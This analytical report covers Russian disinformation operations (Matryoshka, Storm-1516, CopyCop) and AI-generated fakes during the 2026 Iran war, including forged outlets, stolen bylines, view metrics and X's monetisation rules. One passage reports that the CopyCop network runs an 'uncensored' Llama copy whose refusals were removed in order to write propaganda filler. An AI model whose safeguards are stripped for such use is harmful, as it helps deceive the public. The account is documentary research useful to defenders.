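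The operators also still use the older method. The Insider's *Pro-Kremlin Matryoshka bot network spreads fakes about purported European conflict* describes forged videos on X and Bluesky, one with Le Figaro's branding, about an invented quarrel between the Baltic states and the rest of the EU.

### The Le Point story in Google's answers

In April 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels shared a forged article made to look like it came from the French magazine Le Point. It claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who had gone to France for medical treatment had deserted and joined criminal gangs. Le Point said it had never published such a report. The number was also impossible, since NewsGuard found that France had treated about 6,400 Ukrainian soldiers in total, and France 24 counted only about 200 Ukrainians transferred to French hospitals.

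NewsGuard says the story appeared three days later in Google's AI Overview, the automatically written answer above Google's search results. According to Wannenmacher, the answer stated as fact that more than 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had not gone home after treatment in France. The answer drew on a report that cited Le Point.

That sentence left out the criminal gangs, which made it more believable than the forgery. The source also looked more reputable, since a reader on Telegram would have seen a pro-Kremlin channel's name next to the article, while someone searching Google saw an answer that traced back to a well-known magazine. Google's software probably had little else to draw on, because few people write about a made-up event until somebody denies it.

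Google told NewsGuard that it could not reproduce the answer. NewsGuard may still be right, because AI answers can differ between searches and change as new pages appear. But its observation is the only evidence that the answer appeared, and nobody knows how many people saw it.

A court might care about such an error even if it appeared only briefly. In June 2026, MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* reported that a German court had held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, a ruling Google is contesting. The ruling may not help here, because the false claim was about thousands of unnamed soldiers and the magazine would have to show that a mistaken reference to its work had harmed it.

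### Whether to debunk a clip nobody has seen

In July 2025, ISD advised researchers and journalists to report on Matryoshka only when a clip gets real attention, when the operators change tactics, or when a large dataset shows patterns that help people recognise the material. It argued that other coverage gives the clips a new audience and makes the operation seem more powerful than it is. Social Design Agency cited such coverage as proof that Doppelganger was working. CheckFirst takes a milder position, warning against articles about isolated fakes and asking those who do write about one to explain the campaign behind it.

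This advice makes sense for a newspaper with many readers when a clip has 40 views, but it is harder to follow for an outlet whose logo is on the clip. A Euronews viewer who searches for a forged report and finds no denial may reasonably think it is genuine. A clip can also gain attention quickly, as the USAID video showed.

The NATO clip would have been a borderline case under ISD's rule, with many views but little sign of real interest. The Latvian military denied the story on 14 August, a day after the X post that Malashenko examined. Polskie Radio's *Latvia debunks fake video alleging Ukrainian soldier killed NATO troops* (2026) covered the denial on 20 August, and Euronews debunked the clip in September. By then the exercise had been over for weeks, and each new article repeated the claim to people who may not have heard it. The military's post was probably the most useful of the three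 because it reached the public while the clip was still new.

The Le Point case is the best argument against silence. An article confined to a few Telegram channels would have failed all of ISD's tests in April, yet it seems to have reached Google's answers within three days. Forgers don't need many readers if a search engine repeats their work, and that happens more easily when few honest pages discuss the invented event.

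An impersonated outlet could publish a short, dated denial on its own website, where search engines could find it. It could leave the denial off its social media accounts to avoid spreading the story to its followers. Euronews, with 82 known forgeries in about three and a half years, would have published roughly two denials a month. At Matryoshka's present rate of production the number might be much larger, and answering every clip would waste the outlet's time, which seems to be what the operators want.

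## Storm-1516: invented news outlets and stolen bylines

Matryoshka's operators make about a dozen clips a day, and most of them fail. Storm-1516's operators publish far fewer stories and put more work into each. They usually prepare a witness or a forged document, a news site that appears to have broken the story, and several large accounts to repost it. In *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*, an analysis for NewsGuard, Huet, Wolf and Maitland (2026) counted 34 false claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and late February 2026. Posts spreading them drew 274 million views on X. Matryoshka's videos typically spread much less.

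### Actors, documents and paid messengers

In May 2025, the French government body SGDSN released an analysis by its agency Viginum of 77 operations that Storm-1516 had run since August 2023. Viginum thinks the operators hired amateur actors for more than half of them, to play witnesses, read voice-overs or stage scenes. In one early video, a woman posing as an employee of Cartier in New York said that Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, had spent more than a million dollars there. Fact-checkers concluded that the woman was a student who had lived in St Petersburg. One French-speaking man appeared in three operations, once as a reporter from a made-up outlet who was investigating Zelensky's property in France. Most of the actors just read a script, many with strong Eastern European accents.

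By February 2024 the operators were also making faces and voices with AI, so their witnesses, who had often hidden their faces, could now show one. In October 2024 they published a video in which a man identified as Matthew Metro accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of abusing him as a pupil. The real Metro did attend the school where Walz taught, and the operators had probably copied his face, perhaps from his social media pictures. The video got more than five million views on X in under 24 hours.

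In 45 of the 77 operations, the story first appeared on a throwaway account, often in the name of a supposed whistleblower. "Jules Vincent", who claimed to be a freelance environmental journalist, shared posts about ecology on X for 12 days, then released a YouTube video accusing Zelensky and the financier George Soros of planning to bury toxic waste in Ukraine. In at least 18 other operations, the story started on CopyCop, the network of sites run by John Mark Dougan. The operators also paid other people to post stories first. The owner of one American X account admitted receiving $100 to post a false video of Haitians voting illegally.

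In at least half of the operations, they then placed an article in a foreign outlet, usually in Africa or the Middle East, so that later posts could cite a newspaper instead of an anonymous video. The news site The South African admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to run a story claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. At least seven such articles carried a label like "sponsored", but people who read the claims on X would not have seen the label.

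Platforms suspended few of the throwaway accounts, even after journalists had exposed dozens. Bans might have achieved little anyway, because the operators sometimes deleted the accounts or made them private once the story was out. They also posted some videos on two platforms, which lets a whistleblower whose video disappears from one complain of censorship on the other.

The accounts that repost the stories are harder to replace. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, identifies an X account called Johnny Midnight as the most prolific. The account had more than 630,000 followers and a paid checkmark, and had shared almost 60 of the false stories. X banned it after Bloomberg got in touch, then reinstated it a week later without comment. This ban could probably have hurt the campaign more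 than any other.

### Bill Cosby's house

Page Six, the gossip section of the New York Post, is at pagesix.com. On 27 November 2025 someone registered pagesix.now. A few days later the site published a report that Zelensky had bought Bill Cosby's New York townhouse for $29 million through a company called Film Heritage Inc.

The operators had chosen a house that was already in the news. Cosby had put it up for sale at $29 million that September, and the false article referred to a genuine New York Post report about the sale. That report mentioned neither Zelensky nor Film Heritage. VoxUkraine's *FALSE* (2025) found that the house had sold for $28 million on 14 November, not in October as the fake video claimed, and that the city's property register named the buyer as Seven Manor Holding LLC. It also found that the video had the logo of the Page Six Headlines programme but, unlike real episodes,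 did not credit its pictures and lacked the words that appear in the top right corner at the start.

According to Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda fakes Zelensky’s USD 9M New York home purchase*, Russian propagandists had invented Film Heritage, a company supposedly based in Basel, and had already used it in stories about Zelensky buying a hotel in Courchevel and a casino called Vuni Palace. Viginum had traced both properties' websites to CopyCop. Because the company's name was reused, anyone who searched for it could find older stories that seemed to confirm the new one, but fact-checkers could also recognise it at once.

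According to the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media, the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, attributed the story to Storm-1516. Detector Media found that the story had appeared only on the newly created site. Russian outlets then cited that site as the original source.

### What 19.8 million views means

Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* reports that NewsGuard counted 19.8 million views for the Cosby story across 5,087 posts, or about 3,900 views per post. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so someone who scrolls past five copies can add five views. The total doesn't measure how many people watched the video or believed it, or which countries they live in.

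The average is also misleading because views are very unevenly spread. In November 2025 the same operation made a fake video in the style of Ukraine's anti-corruption bureau, claiming that investigators had found $14 million in cash in the office of Zelensky's former chief of staff. It got 4 million views across 4,300 posts. A single post, by an account with a Wagner Group profile picture, got 1.8 million of those views within a day. The other posts must have averaged about 500 views each. Removing that one post in its first hour would probably have prevented more views than removing several thousand of the others.

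The number of posts is also a poor guide to reach. In February 2026 a false story linking Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein got 20.4 million views on X, roughly as many as the Cosby story, but it took 38,000 posts to do so.

View counts are more useful for comparing stories when the same researchers have counted them in the same way. For France and Germany, NewsGuard found 12 false claims with 97 million views in the first half of 2025, and 18 claims with 147 million views in the second half. The average was about 8 million views per claim in both periods, so total views grew because the campaign spread more claims.

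Better evidence of influence comes from cases where someone with power repeats a story. In November 2023 DC Weekly, an early invented outlet, reported that associates of Zelensky had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen aid money. The BBC's *How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid* reports that the brokers said both yachts were still for sale and that the sales documents appear to be forgeries. JD Vance, then a senator and now the US vice-president, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed more aid to Ukraine, though he might well have opposed it anyway.

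### How big the campaign is

Researchers' totals for Storm-1516 range from 24 to more than 190 because they counted different things. Maitland and Lee (2025), in *400 and Counting*, counted only false claims about the war in Ukraine and found 24 from Storm-1516 in 2025, compared with 15 from the state outlets RT and Sputnik combined. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) covers only campaigns against Armenia.

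| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGDSN | August 2023 to early March 2025 | Operations against any target | 77 |
| Meduza, from Bloomberg | August 2023 to April 2026 | Stories on any subject | More than 190 |
| Maitland and Lee | 2025 | False claims about the war in Ukraine | 24 |
| Huet and colleagues | January 2025 to February 2026 | False claims about France and Germany | 34 |
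| DFRLab | Spring 2025 to July 2026 | Campaigns against Armenia | 45 |

If the operations Viginum counted are roughly comparable to the stories Bloomberg counted, these two broadest counts put Storm-1516's output at about four a month up to March 2025 and about eight a month after that. This fits Bloomberg's finding that output in the first quarter of 2026 was double that of a year earlier.

The campaign has many more websites than stories. By 25 March 2025 Viginum had linked at least 293 sites to CopyCop, some dating back to 2017, and found that Dougan had registered at least 84 on a single day. Recorded Future then reported at least 200 new sites from March 2025. The two lists may overlap a little, since the operators registered some of the new sites in January and February.

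The new sites are also less numerous than they look. Recorded Future's list for France contains 139 addresses, but 37 of them are mirrors, copies of other sites in the network that keep the content available if one address goes down. That leaves about 100 separate French sites. Most sites in the network are spares. Of the 35 American sites Recorded Future found, only six had carried one of the campaign's own stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 republished ordinary news that an AI model had rewritten. Blocking a site after it publishes a false story therefore does little to hinder the operators, who have dozens more that look established.

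### Real reporters' names on false stories

Invented outlets have no reputation, so the operators often publish stories under the names of real journalists. Courrier France 24, an invented outlet, published a story claiming that the French nuclear company Orano was shipping radioactive waste to Armenia. The byline belonged to Romain Fiaschetti, who writes mainly about entertainment and sport for the magazine Public and had never heard of the site. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* reports that Public then discovered the site had impersonated several of the magazine's other journalists. Researchers at the Gnida Project, who uncovered the campaign, found stolen names and photographs on other sites too. A false story that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had killed a family of polar bears on a hunting trip in Canada carried the bylines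 of several Toronto Star staff members.

The stolen bylines don't always match the copied outlet. The Epstein story appeared on a copy of the French website FranceSoir under the name of Victor Cousin, who reports for Le Parisien. In November 2025 a copy of the Daily Express claimed that Merz had injured an airport worker while flying his own plane, and credited the story to Deirdre Durkan-Simonds of the Daily Mail. Many readers would never notice the mismatch, and anyone who searched for either name would find a real journalist's work. Huet and colleagues counted nine French journalists, including Cousin, whose names the operators had misused since June 2025.

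Stealing a byline carries a legal risk that inventing one does not, because the victim can complain. Public's editor-in-chief said the magazine had contacted its lawyer and would probably take legal action. But it is difficult to find someone to sue. Recorded Future found that the operators had registered the French sites through at least 43 throwaway email addresses.

### When nobody owns the name

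Platforms' impersonation rules protect people and organisations that exist. The New York Post could therefore object to pagesix.now as a misuse of its name and logo, but nobody can make that complaint about Boston Times or London Crier, two papers CopyCop invented. To act against an invented outlet, a moderator has to show that its stories are false or that hidden operators control its accounts, and either takes longer than comparing two logos.

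Some names fall between the two types. At least five addresses on Recorded Future's French list contain "france24". The broadcaster France 24 might have grounds to object, even though the sites do not copy its pages. Other CopyCop sites use the names of local newspapers that have closed.

Rules that platforms can enforce without a complaint from a real news outlet are more useful here. Around 30 TikTok accounts, for example, used AI presenters to aim false news at Singapore and Malaysia. TikTok can act against accounts like these under its rules on deceptive networks and on labelling realistic AI-made video. However, an operator can comply with the labelling rule and keep publishing false stories.

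Storm-1516 has moved towards copying real outlets, even though invented ones are hard to remove. NewsGuard noticed the change in 2025, and by December it had identified nine outlets whose branding the campaign had stolen, including The Sun, the Kyiv Independent and Bellingcat. The campaign probably changed because a single story doesn't need its website for long. The airport story got 7.8 million views in its first four days, and trademark complaints are rarely resolved that fast. An invented paper needs months of filler articles before it looks established, whereas readers recognise a copy of Page Six on the day it opens. It makes sense to use copies for quick scandals and invented papers for longer work.

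### What a ban by an AI company reaches

OpenAI banned Stop News, a probably Russian operation, and caught it again when it returned. The ban applied only to OpenAI's own service, but it delayed the operators, and investigators learned how they worked by catching them again.

A ban does nothing about a model that runs on the operators' own machines. Recorded Future pieced together the evidence that CopyCop works this way from several sources:

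- An article on one of the American sites contained a leftover message from the model, which explained that it would rewrite the text "within my knowledge cutoff of January 2023". This is close to the cutoff of Meta's Llama 3, and models often get the date slightly wrong.
- Dougan said at a Moscow round table in January 2025 that he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on, and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama.
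- A French television interview with Dougan showed a script that called Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer.

An uncensored model is a copy that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Meta cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, and no company sees what users ask those copies to write. Dougan had complained at the same event that Western models were no good for promoting Russian news.

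Bloomberg, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reported that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for the campaign's servers and AI tools. Sanctions are the main measure against these backers, but they haven't visibly deterred Dougan, who denies working for the Russian government. The European Union sanctioned him for influence operations in December 2025. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* reports that Russia gave him a medal that month.

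Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. Recorded Future thinks this is why the network, which runs its own model, keeps publishing mistakes like the leftover message. This weakness is probably temporary, since newer open models follow instructions much better. The models mostly write the filler around the false stories, and the operators could still hire actors and forge invoices if every AI company shut them out.

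### The French presidential election

France will elect a new president in two rounds, on 18 April and 2 May 2027. In the summer of 2026, pro-Russian networks targeted three likely candidates. *Can Russian Meddling Swing France's Presidential Election?* (Laborde, 2026) counts all three among the most pro-Ukrainian in the race. Storm-1516 was not responsible for all of these attacks.

| Politician | False claim | Attribution |
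|---|---|---|
| Édouard Philippe, centrist former prime minister | He is in poor health | Storm-1516, by a French security source |
| Raphaël Glucksmann, left-wing member of the European Parliament | His partner, the journalist Léa Salamé, bribed media to support him | Storm-1516, by the same source |
| Gabriel Attal, centrist former prime minister | He may have Parkinson's disease | Matryoshka, by Viginum with high confidence |

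The operation against Glucksmann was the most elaborate. Its operators copied the website of Blast, a French online outlet, and added false documents, AI-made voices and a video that Glucksmann called "completely fake", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026). The story also implicated Edwy Plenel, another well-known journalist. The attribution of the Attal story comes from Teraz.sk's *Paríž vyšetruje pokusy Ruska zasahovať do kampane pred voľbami* (2026).

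Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry into the Glucksmann video on 6 August (Loupia 2026, *Après un deepfake visant Raphaël Glucksmann, le parquet ouvre une enquête*). On 18 August they confirmed that they were also investigating the claims about Philippe and Attal. According to LCP's *Présidentielle 2027*, they acted on their own initiative, before receiving complaints from Attal and Glucksmann. Investigators can compel French companies to hand over records and might identify people in France whom the operators paid. They are much less likely to reach the organisers if, as Western officials believe, the organisers work for Russian military intelligence.

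Very few internet users had seen the fakes themselves, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026), although the media covered them widely. Most French people who know of the bribery accusation against Salamé probably learned of it from reports that it was false. Glucksmann had denounced the operation on social media on 3 August, the day before AFP's report. He could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on his partner, but his denial gave the story a much larger audience than its makers had found. Fakes do not always have so few viewers. The February story about Macron and Epstein had millions of views, and the French foreign ministry answered it on its X rebuttal account, @FrenchResponse.

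The French government has favoured publicising foreign influence campaigns for some time. The Foreign Ministry condemned Storm-1516 in *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), on the day Viginum's analysis came out. Before the March 2026 municipal elections, Viginum gave local politicians a guide to spotting such campaigns. In October 2026 the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the presidential election since the summer. David (2026) reported in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations » numériques d'ingérences étrangères* that the Senate was then examining a bill to strengthen the state's powers against foreign interference, and that senators thought it did not go far enough.

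## AI images of the 2026 Iran war

The false pictures of the Iran war had no overall organiser, unlike Doppelganger, Matryoshka and Storm-1516, whose organisers decide what the operators publish. Iranian officials posted some, accounts posing as news feeds or satellite analysts posted others, and many came from X users hoping to earn money from views.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, several Gulf states and US bases in the region. By 4 March, Shayan Sardarizadeh, who debunks war footage for the BBC, thought the war might already have produced more viral AI-made images and videos than any other conflict, according to *AI on the frontlines*, the EBU's roundup of fact-checks by European broadcasters.

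Genuine pictures were scarce. The Iranian government was restricting internet access, and Planet Labs, which sells satellite images, extended its delay on detailed pictures of the region from four days to two weeks. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs' competitor Vantor was also blocking images of US and allied bases. People who wanted to know what Iran had hit often had no genuine pictures to compare with the fakes.

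### Who posted the fakes

Some of the fakes came openly from the Iranian state. Its embassy in Austria posted a picture of a bloodstained school backpack. Google's detector found that the picture contained SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add. The Tehran Times, a state-aligned English-language newspaper, posted a fake satellite image. Telegram channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards shared "apocalyptic footage" of missiles hitting an Israeli city. Factnameh pointed out in *A War of Narratives Powered by AI* that the city's rooftops all repeated the same pattern.

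Clemson University researchers also linked about 60 covert accounts on X, Instagram and Bluesky to the Revolutionary Guards (Tuquero, 2026). The operators had posed as Latina women in Texas or as people from the British Isles, and had won followers with posts about immigration or Scottish independence. After 28 February they switched to defending the regime. Unlike Doppelganger's single-use accounts, these had built up followings that a ban would take away.

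State-linked pictures also reached real newsrooms. Der Spiegel published several images in its Iran coverage that were very likely AI-generated, and later removed them. They came from the agency SalamPix and had entered German picture databases through a French agency, Abaca Press. An Iranian photographer admitted feeding images from a Revolutionary Guards platform into this supply chain without labelling them.

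Iran's opponents used synthetic media too. Benjamin Netanyahu's official account posted a 72-second video in which the Israeli prime minister urged Iranians in Farsi to overthrow their government. He doesn't speak Farsi, and the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that AI had generated the audio. Other people shared an AI video of Revolutionary Guards supposedly fleeing to Afghanistan, holding up passports covered in unreadable characters.

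The second group of accounts posed as news or open-source intelligence (OSINT) feeds, which analyse public material such as satellite pictures. One impersonated MizarVision, a satellite analysis company in Shanghai. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) describes how the account's owner opened it in January, used the company's logo and gave the location as "Chinatown, Portland". One post showed a real picture of the Ras Laffan refinery in Qatar with several plumes of smoke pasted on, all at nearly the same stage. MizarVision publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, so X users had no genuine account to compare with the fake.

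Some of these accounts existed before the war under other names. The OSINT analyst Tal Hagin told Tuquero that he had seen accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis. Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) describes a TikTok account that had been dormant for months and began posting AI videos of Iranian attacks as soon as the war started. Its stated location was Los Angeles, but Cyabra placed it in Iran. Several of its captions seemed to include the prompts its owner had given the video generator. Even so, one of its videos got 2.9 million views.

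Matryoshka's operators also spread a warning in the name of Israeli intelligence, according to The Journal's *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation*, an Associated Press report. The warning told Israelis in Germany and the United States to be careful in public or stay indoors.

The third group wanted money. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said on 3 March that "99%" of the accounts spreading AI war videos were trying to profit from X's payments to popular accounts. He may be right, since X can see whom it pays, but X doesn't publish how many accounts are in the scheme, and outsiders can't check his figure. In *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops*, a report for CNN, Dale found the motives behind many of the fakes hard to identify. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Tuquero that he had seen accounts in India and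 Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, some apparently for money.

A single fake can pass through all three groups. In *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center*, a running tally for NewsGuard, Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) found that false claims about the war overwhelmingly favoured Iran but that only a handful had started with Iranian state media. NewsGuard also told Euronews that many of the doctored images in Iranian outlets came from outside the country, so Iranian propagandists could often use fakes that strangers had made.

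### The destroyed radar in Qatar

On 28 February the Tehran Times posted two satellite images on X, labelled "before vs after", and claimed they showed an American radar in Qatar that Iran had "completely destroyed". By 29 March the post had more than 950,000 views. The Tehran Times is a real newspaper, so it did not need to impersonate anyone, unlike BloombergFeed's owner in 2023.

The pictures showed a site in a different country, the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. The "before" image matches a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, and the "after" image was an AI-altered copy in which some buildings had changed shape. BBC Verify noticed that three vehicles were in exactly the same places in both images, which were supposedly taken a year apart, and Google's detector found a SynthID watermark. This evidence does not show who altered the image or whether the newspaper's staff knew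 it had been altered.

Iran had hit the real radar, however, an AN/FPS-132 early-warning radar at Umm Dahal in Qatar that reportedly cost $1.1 billion under a 2013 deal. Sam Lair of the Center for Nonproliferation Studies examined a Planet Labs image from 3 March for ABC News and saw debris from the radar's northeastern face and runoff from firefighting (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026, *US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck*). In April The Aviationist (2026) examined photographs that appeared to show the same damage from the ground, with burnt components and wiring, and concluded that they did not show whether the radar could be repaired.

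The base in Bahrain had also suffered real damage. A video shows what seems to be a drone hitting a radar dome there on 28 February. The forger invented damage to a base that Iran had attacked, and the newspaper presented the image as showing a radar in another country that Iran also attacked.

Accounts supporting the Iranian government circulated a second fake image of the Qatar radar, which showed the antenna as a solid octagon on the ground. Factnameh compared it with a genuine satellite image, in which the antenna consists of circular panels inside an octagonal frame on top of a large building.

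Someone who read only that the Tehran Times picture was fake might have concluded that Iran had missed the radar, but the debunking did not prove that. Lair's image, which was three days newer than the forgery, supports neither that conclusion nor the newspaper's claim that the radar was gone. If Planet Labs had already had its two-week delay in place, the public would not have seen Lair's image until the middle of March.

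### The sinking of USS Abraham Lincoln

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln with ballistic missiles. On 1 March US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, replied that the missiles "didn't even come close". The same day an X account called rkmtimes, whose name suggests a newspaper, posted a video claiming that Iran had sunk the ship in the Persian Gulf. *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the video had eight million views by midday on 2 March.

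*Video Does NOT Show Iranian Missile Striking Or Sinking U.S.S. 'Abraham Lincoln'* (Malashenko, 2026) traces the clip to a TikTok post from 28 February. That version had red bands with Arabic text announcing, as breaking news, that Iran had bombed a US carrier in the Red Sea. Within about a day, the claim had changed to place the attack in a different sea and say the ship had sunk. News reports at the time placed the real carrier in the Arabian Sea.

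The aircraft on the deck in the video looked normal from afar, but up close they were a mass of fused wings. The real ship has empty deck on both sides of the painted runway lines, but the ship in the video had none on one side. Its edge was clean, which ruled out missile damage. Malashenko thought the blurry quality was probably deliberate. She couldn't tell whether the clip came from an AI model or from Arma 3, a war game whose footage people often pass off as real.

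The circumstances were stronger evidence that the video was fake than its flaws were. The Lincoln has a crew of at least 3,000, but by the end of the war's third day the United States had reported six deaths in total. As with the Pentagon picture, no eyewitness had come forward.

The rkmtimes clip was only one of several pictures that supposedly showed the Lincoln on fire.

| What people shared | What it was | Made with AI? |
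|---|---|---|
| The rkmtimes clip | Origin unknown | Possibly |
| A clip of a burning carrier | An August 2025 Instagram video from Google's Veo 2 | Yes |
| A still with the Gemini logo in one corner | An image from Google's AI tools | Yes |
| A second clip of a burning carrier | Apparently Arma 3 footage, online since June 2025 | No |
| A video of a burning warship | The 2020 fire on USS Bonhomme Richard in San Diego | No |
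| An older still | An image online since June 2013 | No |

AFP traced the Veo 2 video, according to Particle's *U.S. Rejects Iranian Claim It Hit USS Abraham Lincoln*. This may be the rkmtimes clip, since copies of that clip on X had an Instagram watermark, but the published checks neither confirm this nor rule it out. Full Fact is the source for the still with the logo. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show U.S. Aircraft Carrier Abraham Lincoln On Fire*, identified the apparent game footage, which had already circulated with the same false claim during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. Alphonso (2026) recognised the San Diego fire.

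### How many fakes, and how many views

New York Times journalists Stuart A. Thompson and Alexander Cardia identified "over 110 unique A.I.-generated images and videos" of the war in two weeks. Theirs is the most widely repeated count, though some accounts attribute it to researchers. Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution* reproduces the opening of their 13 March article. They counted each fake once, however often it was posted, and included only those they found, so the true number must be higher.

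Other counts are much larger because they measure something else. The table includes an early NewsGuard estimate cited in the AFP report *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026).

| Count | Period | What it covers | Items | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, in Chopra | To 4 March | Fabricated visuals that exaggerate Iran's strength, X only | Not given | 21.9 million |
| Cyabra | 28 February to 7 March | Posts promoting Iran's side on four platforms | Over 37,000 | 145 million |
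| BBC Verify | About the first week | AI videos and fake satellite images | Not given | Hundreds of millions |
| The New York Times | First two weeks | Different AI images and videos | Over 110 | Millions |
| Marchl and colleagues | To 28 August | False claims of every kind | 151 | Hundreds of millions |

Cyabra's total of 37,000 items is the easiest to misread because its summary describes them as AI-generated or manipulated, while later pages call them content promoting Iran's narrative, which could include genuine footage and sincere opinion. Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells this kind of analysis, described a coordinated campaign by tens of thousands of fake accounts. But it appears to have classed only 19 percent of the accounts as fake and attributed about 18 million potential views to them, roughly an eighth of the total. If so, most of the potential views came from accounts that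 Cyabra considered real.

The figures for AI fakes don't contradict one another, because one fake can appear in hundreds of posts. BBC Verify found a single AI video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts. The safest summary is that over a hundred different AI fakes drew at least tens of millions of views in the first two weeks of the war.

Cyabra's breakdown by platform is useful even if its total is too broad. TikTok accounted for 72 percent of the views, Facebook for 18 percent and X for about 10 percent. But most of the published fact-checks and policy debate concern X, partly because researchers can see more of what happens there.

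### Footage that was not AI

Much of the misleading footage involved no AI. People often reused footage of old Iranian missile attacks on Israel, which look much like new ones. A post showing a launch from October 2024 as an attack on Dubai got 4.4 million views, according to Israel National News, one and a half times as many as the most popular video from Cyabra's dormant TikTok account. Others presented ruins from the 2023 earthquake in Turkey as Tel Aviv, and a car accident in Riyadh as a drone attack on the US embassy there.

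Community Notes offer a rough measure of the proportion. In an analysis for Brookings, an American think tank, a researcher searched X users' notes for AI-related terms and found more than 5,000 notes containing one since the start of the war. That was a record, but such terms appeared in only about 7 to 8 percent of all notes over the previous two months, up from 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election.

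This suggests that more than 90 percent of disputed posts on X had nothing to do with AI, but the notes covered every subject, not only the war, so the AI share of war footage could easily be higher. On the other hand, the search terms included "bot" and "palm" (once the name of a Google model), which must have matched some unrelated notes, and some people wrongly call genuine pictures AI.

Marchl and colleagues found that the false claims they tracked shifted during the war from miscaptioned photos and videos towards AI fabrications. This makes sense, because forgers soon run out of old footage that fits the day's news. On 1 March, for example, US Central Command released footage of strikes on Iranian warplanes. Pro-Iran accounts were soon sharing videos of men painting aircraft shapes on a runway, as supposed proof that the Americans had bombed decoys. Forgers were unlikely to find old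 footage of such a scene. A fake satellite image of one of these decoys had gibberish where the coordinates should have been, according to Arab News' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*.

### What X pays for views

X shares revenue with popular accounts according to how many people see and respond to their posts. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that an account needs a paid subscription and five million organic impressions within three months to qualify. X does not publish its rates, but Graham estimated that it then pays about $8 to $12 per million impressions from users with a verified badge.

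Viral AI content earns little by Graham's own figures, although he called it "basically a money printer". If all eight million views on the rkmtimes post had come from verified users, it would have earned $64 to $96. An account with the minimum five million impressions would earn at most $40 to $60 in three months and pay about $24 for the subscription. The business works for people who post constantly, spend almost nothing on each video and live where $100 buys a lot. AI generators suit them well. Victoire Rio, who directs the non-profit What To Fix, told BBC Verify that people can now automate almost the whole process from generating a video to posting it.

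### The 90-day penalty

On 3 March, three days after the attack on Iran began, Bier announced that X would suspend creators from revenue sharing for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing that AI had made them. A second violation would exclude them permanently. X identifies violations through Community Notes and the metadata that some AI tools attach to files, but anyone can remove metadata, and most proposed notes never appear publicly.

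The rule doesn't cover most of the material described so far. It applies to AI videos, which excludes the Tehran Times's radar picture and the Gemini still of the Lincoln. Old footage and game clips are not AI, so people who post them can keep earning. According to Dale, the overwhelming majority of X users are outside the scheme and so have no revenue to lose. The penalty stops payments but doesn't remove the post or reduce its reach, and it doesn't affect TikTok or Meta's platforms. Neither company answered when the BBC and CNN asked about fakes of the war.

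The penalty is probably light for those the policy does reach. Graham estimates that someone who just qualifies would lose no more than $60 over 90 days. The permanent exclusion matters more, but a determined owner could start again with another account. Alexios Mantzarlis still called the policy a "reasonable countermeasure" because it weakened the incentive to post fakes. His only doubt was whether X could catch most violations without also punishing innocent users.

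Researchers saw little change in the following days. Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war, according to Channels TV's *AI Fakes About Iran-US War Swirl On X Despite Policy Crackdown*. He pointed to a badge holder's AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike on Israel, which had more views than Bier's announcement. AFP's fact-checkers kept finding new fakes from paying accounts. The Burj Khalifa video whose owner had ignored Bier's request for a label passed two million views. This evidence covers only about the first two weeks, and Bodnar and AFP could not see which accounts had lost payments. AFP asked X how many accounts it had suspended from the scheme and got no reply.

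By November the same kind of business was thriving with celebrities as its subject. Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, found many X accounts posting real celebrity photographs altered with AI. On 2 November an account called Prince Uk showed the singer Miley Cyrus as dangerously thin and blamed a divorce. A week later it made her look several sizes larger by putting her face on an old photograph of the actress Lena Dunham, and asked how her body had changed so fast.

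Many of the accounts were in Africa, often Nigeria, though some claimed to be American. They commented on one another's posts, probably to increase their reach. Most had the badge that users need to earn money on X. Dupré inferred the motive from this and had no payment records. X did not respond to her either. The March rule would not have applied to these posts, because they are still images unrelated to war.

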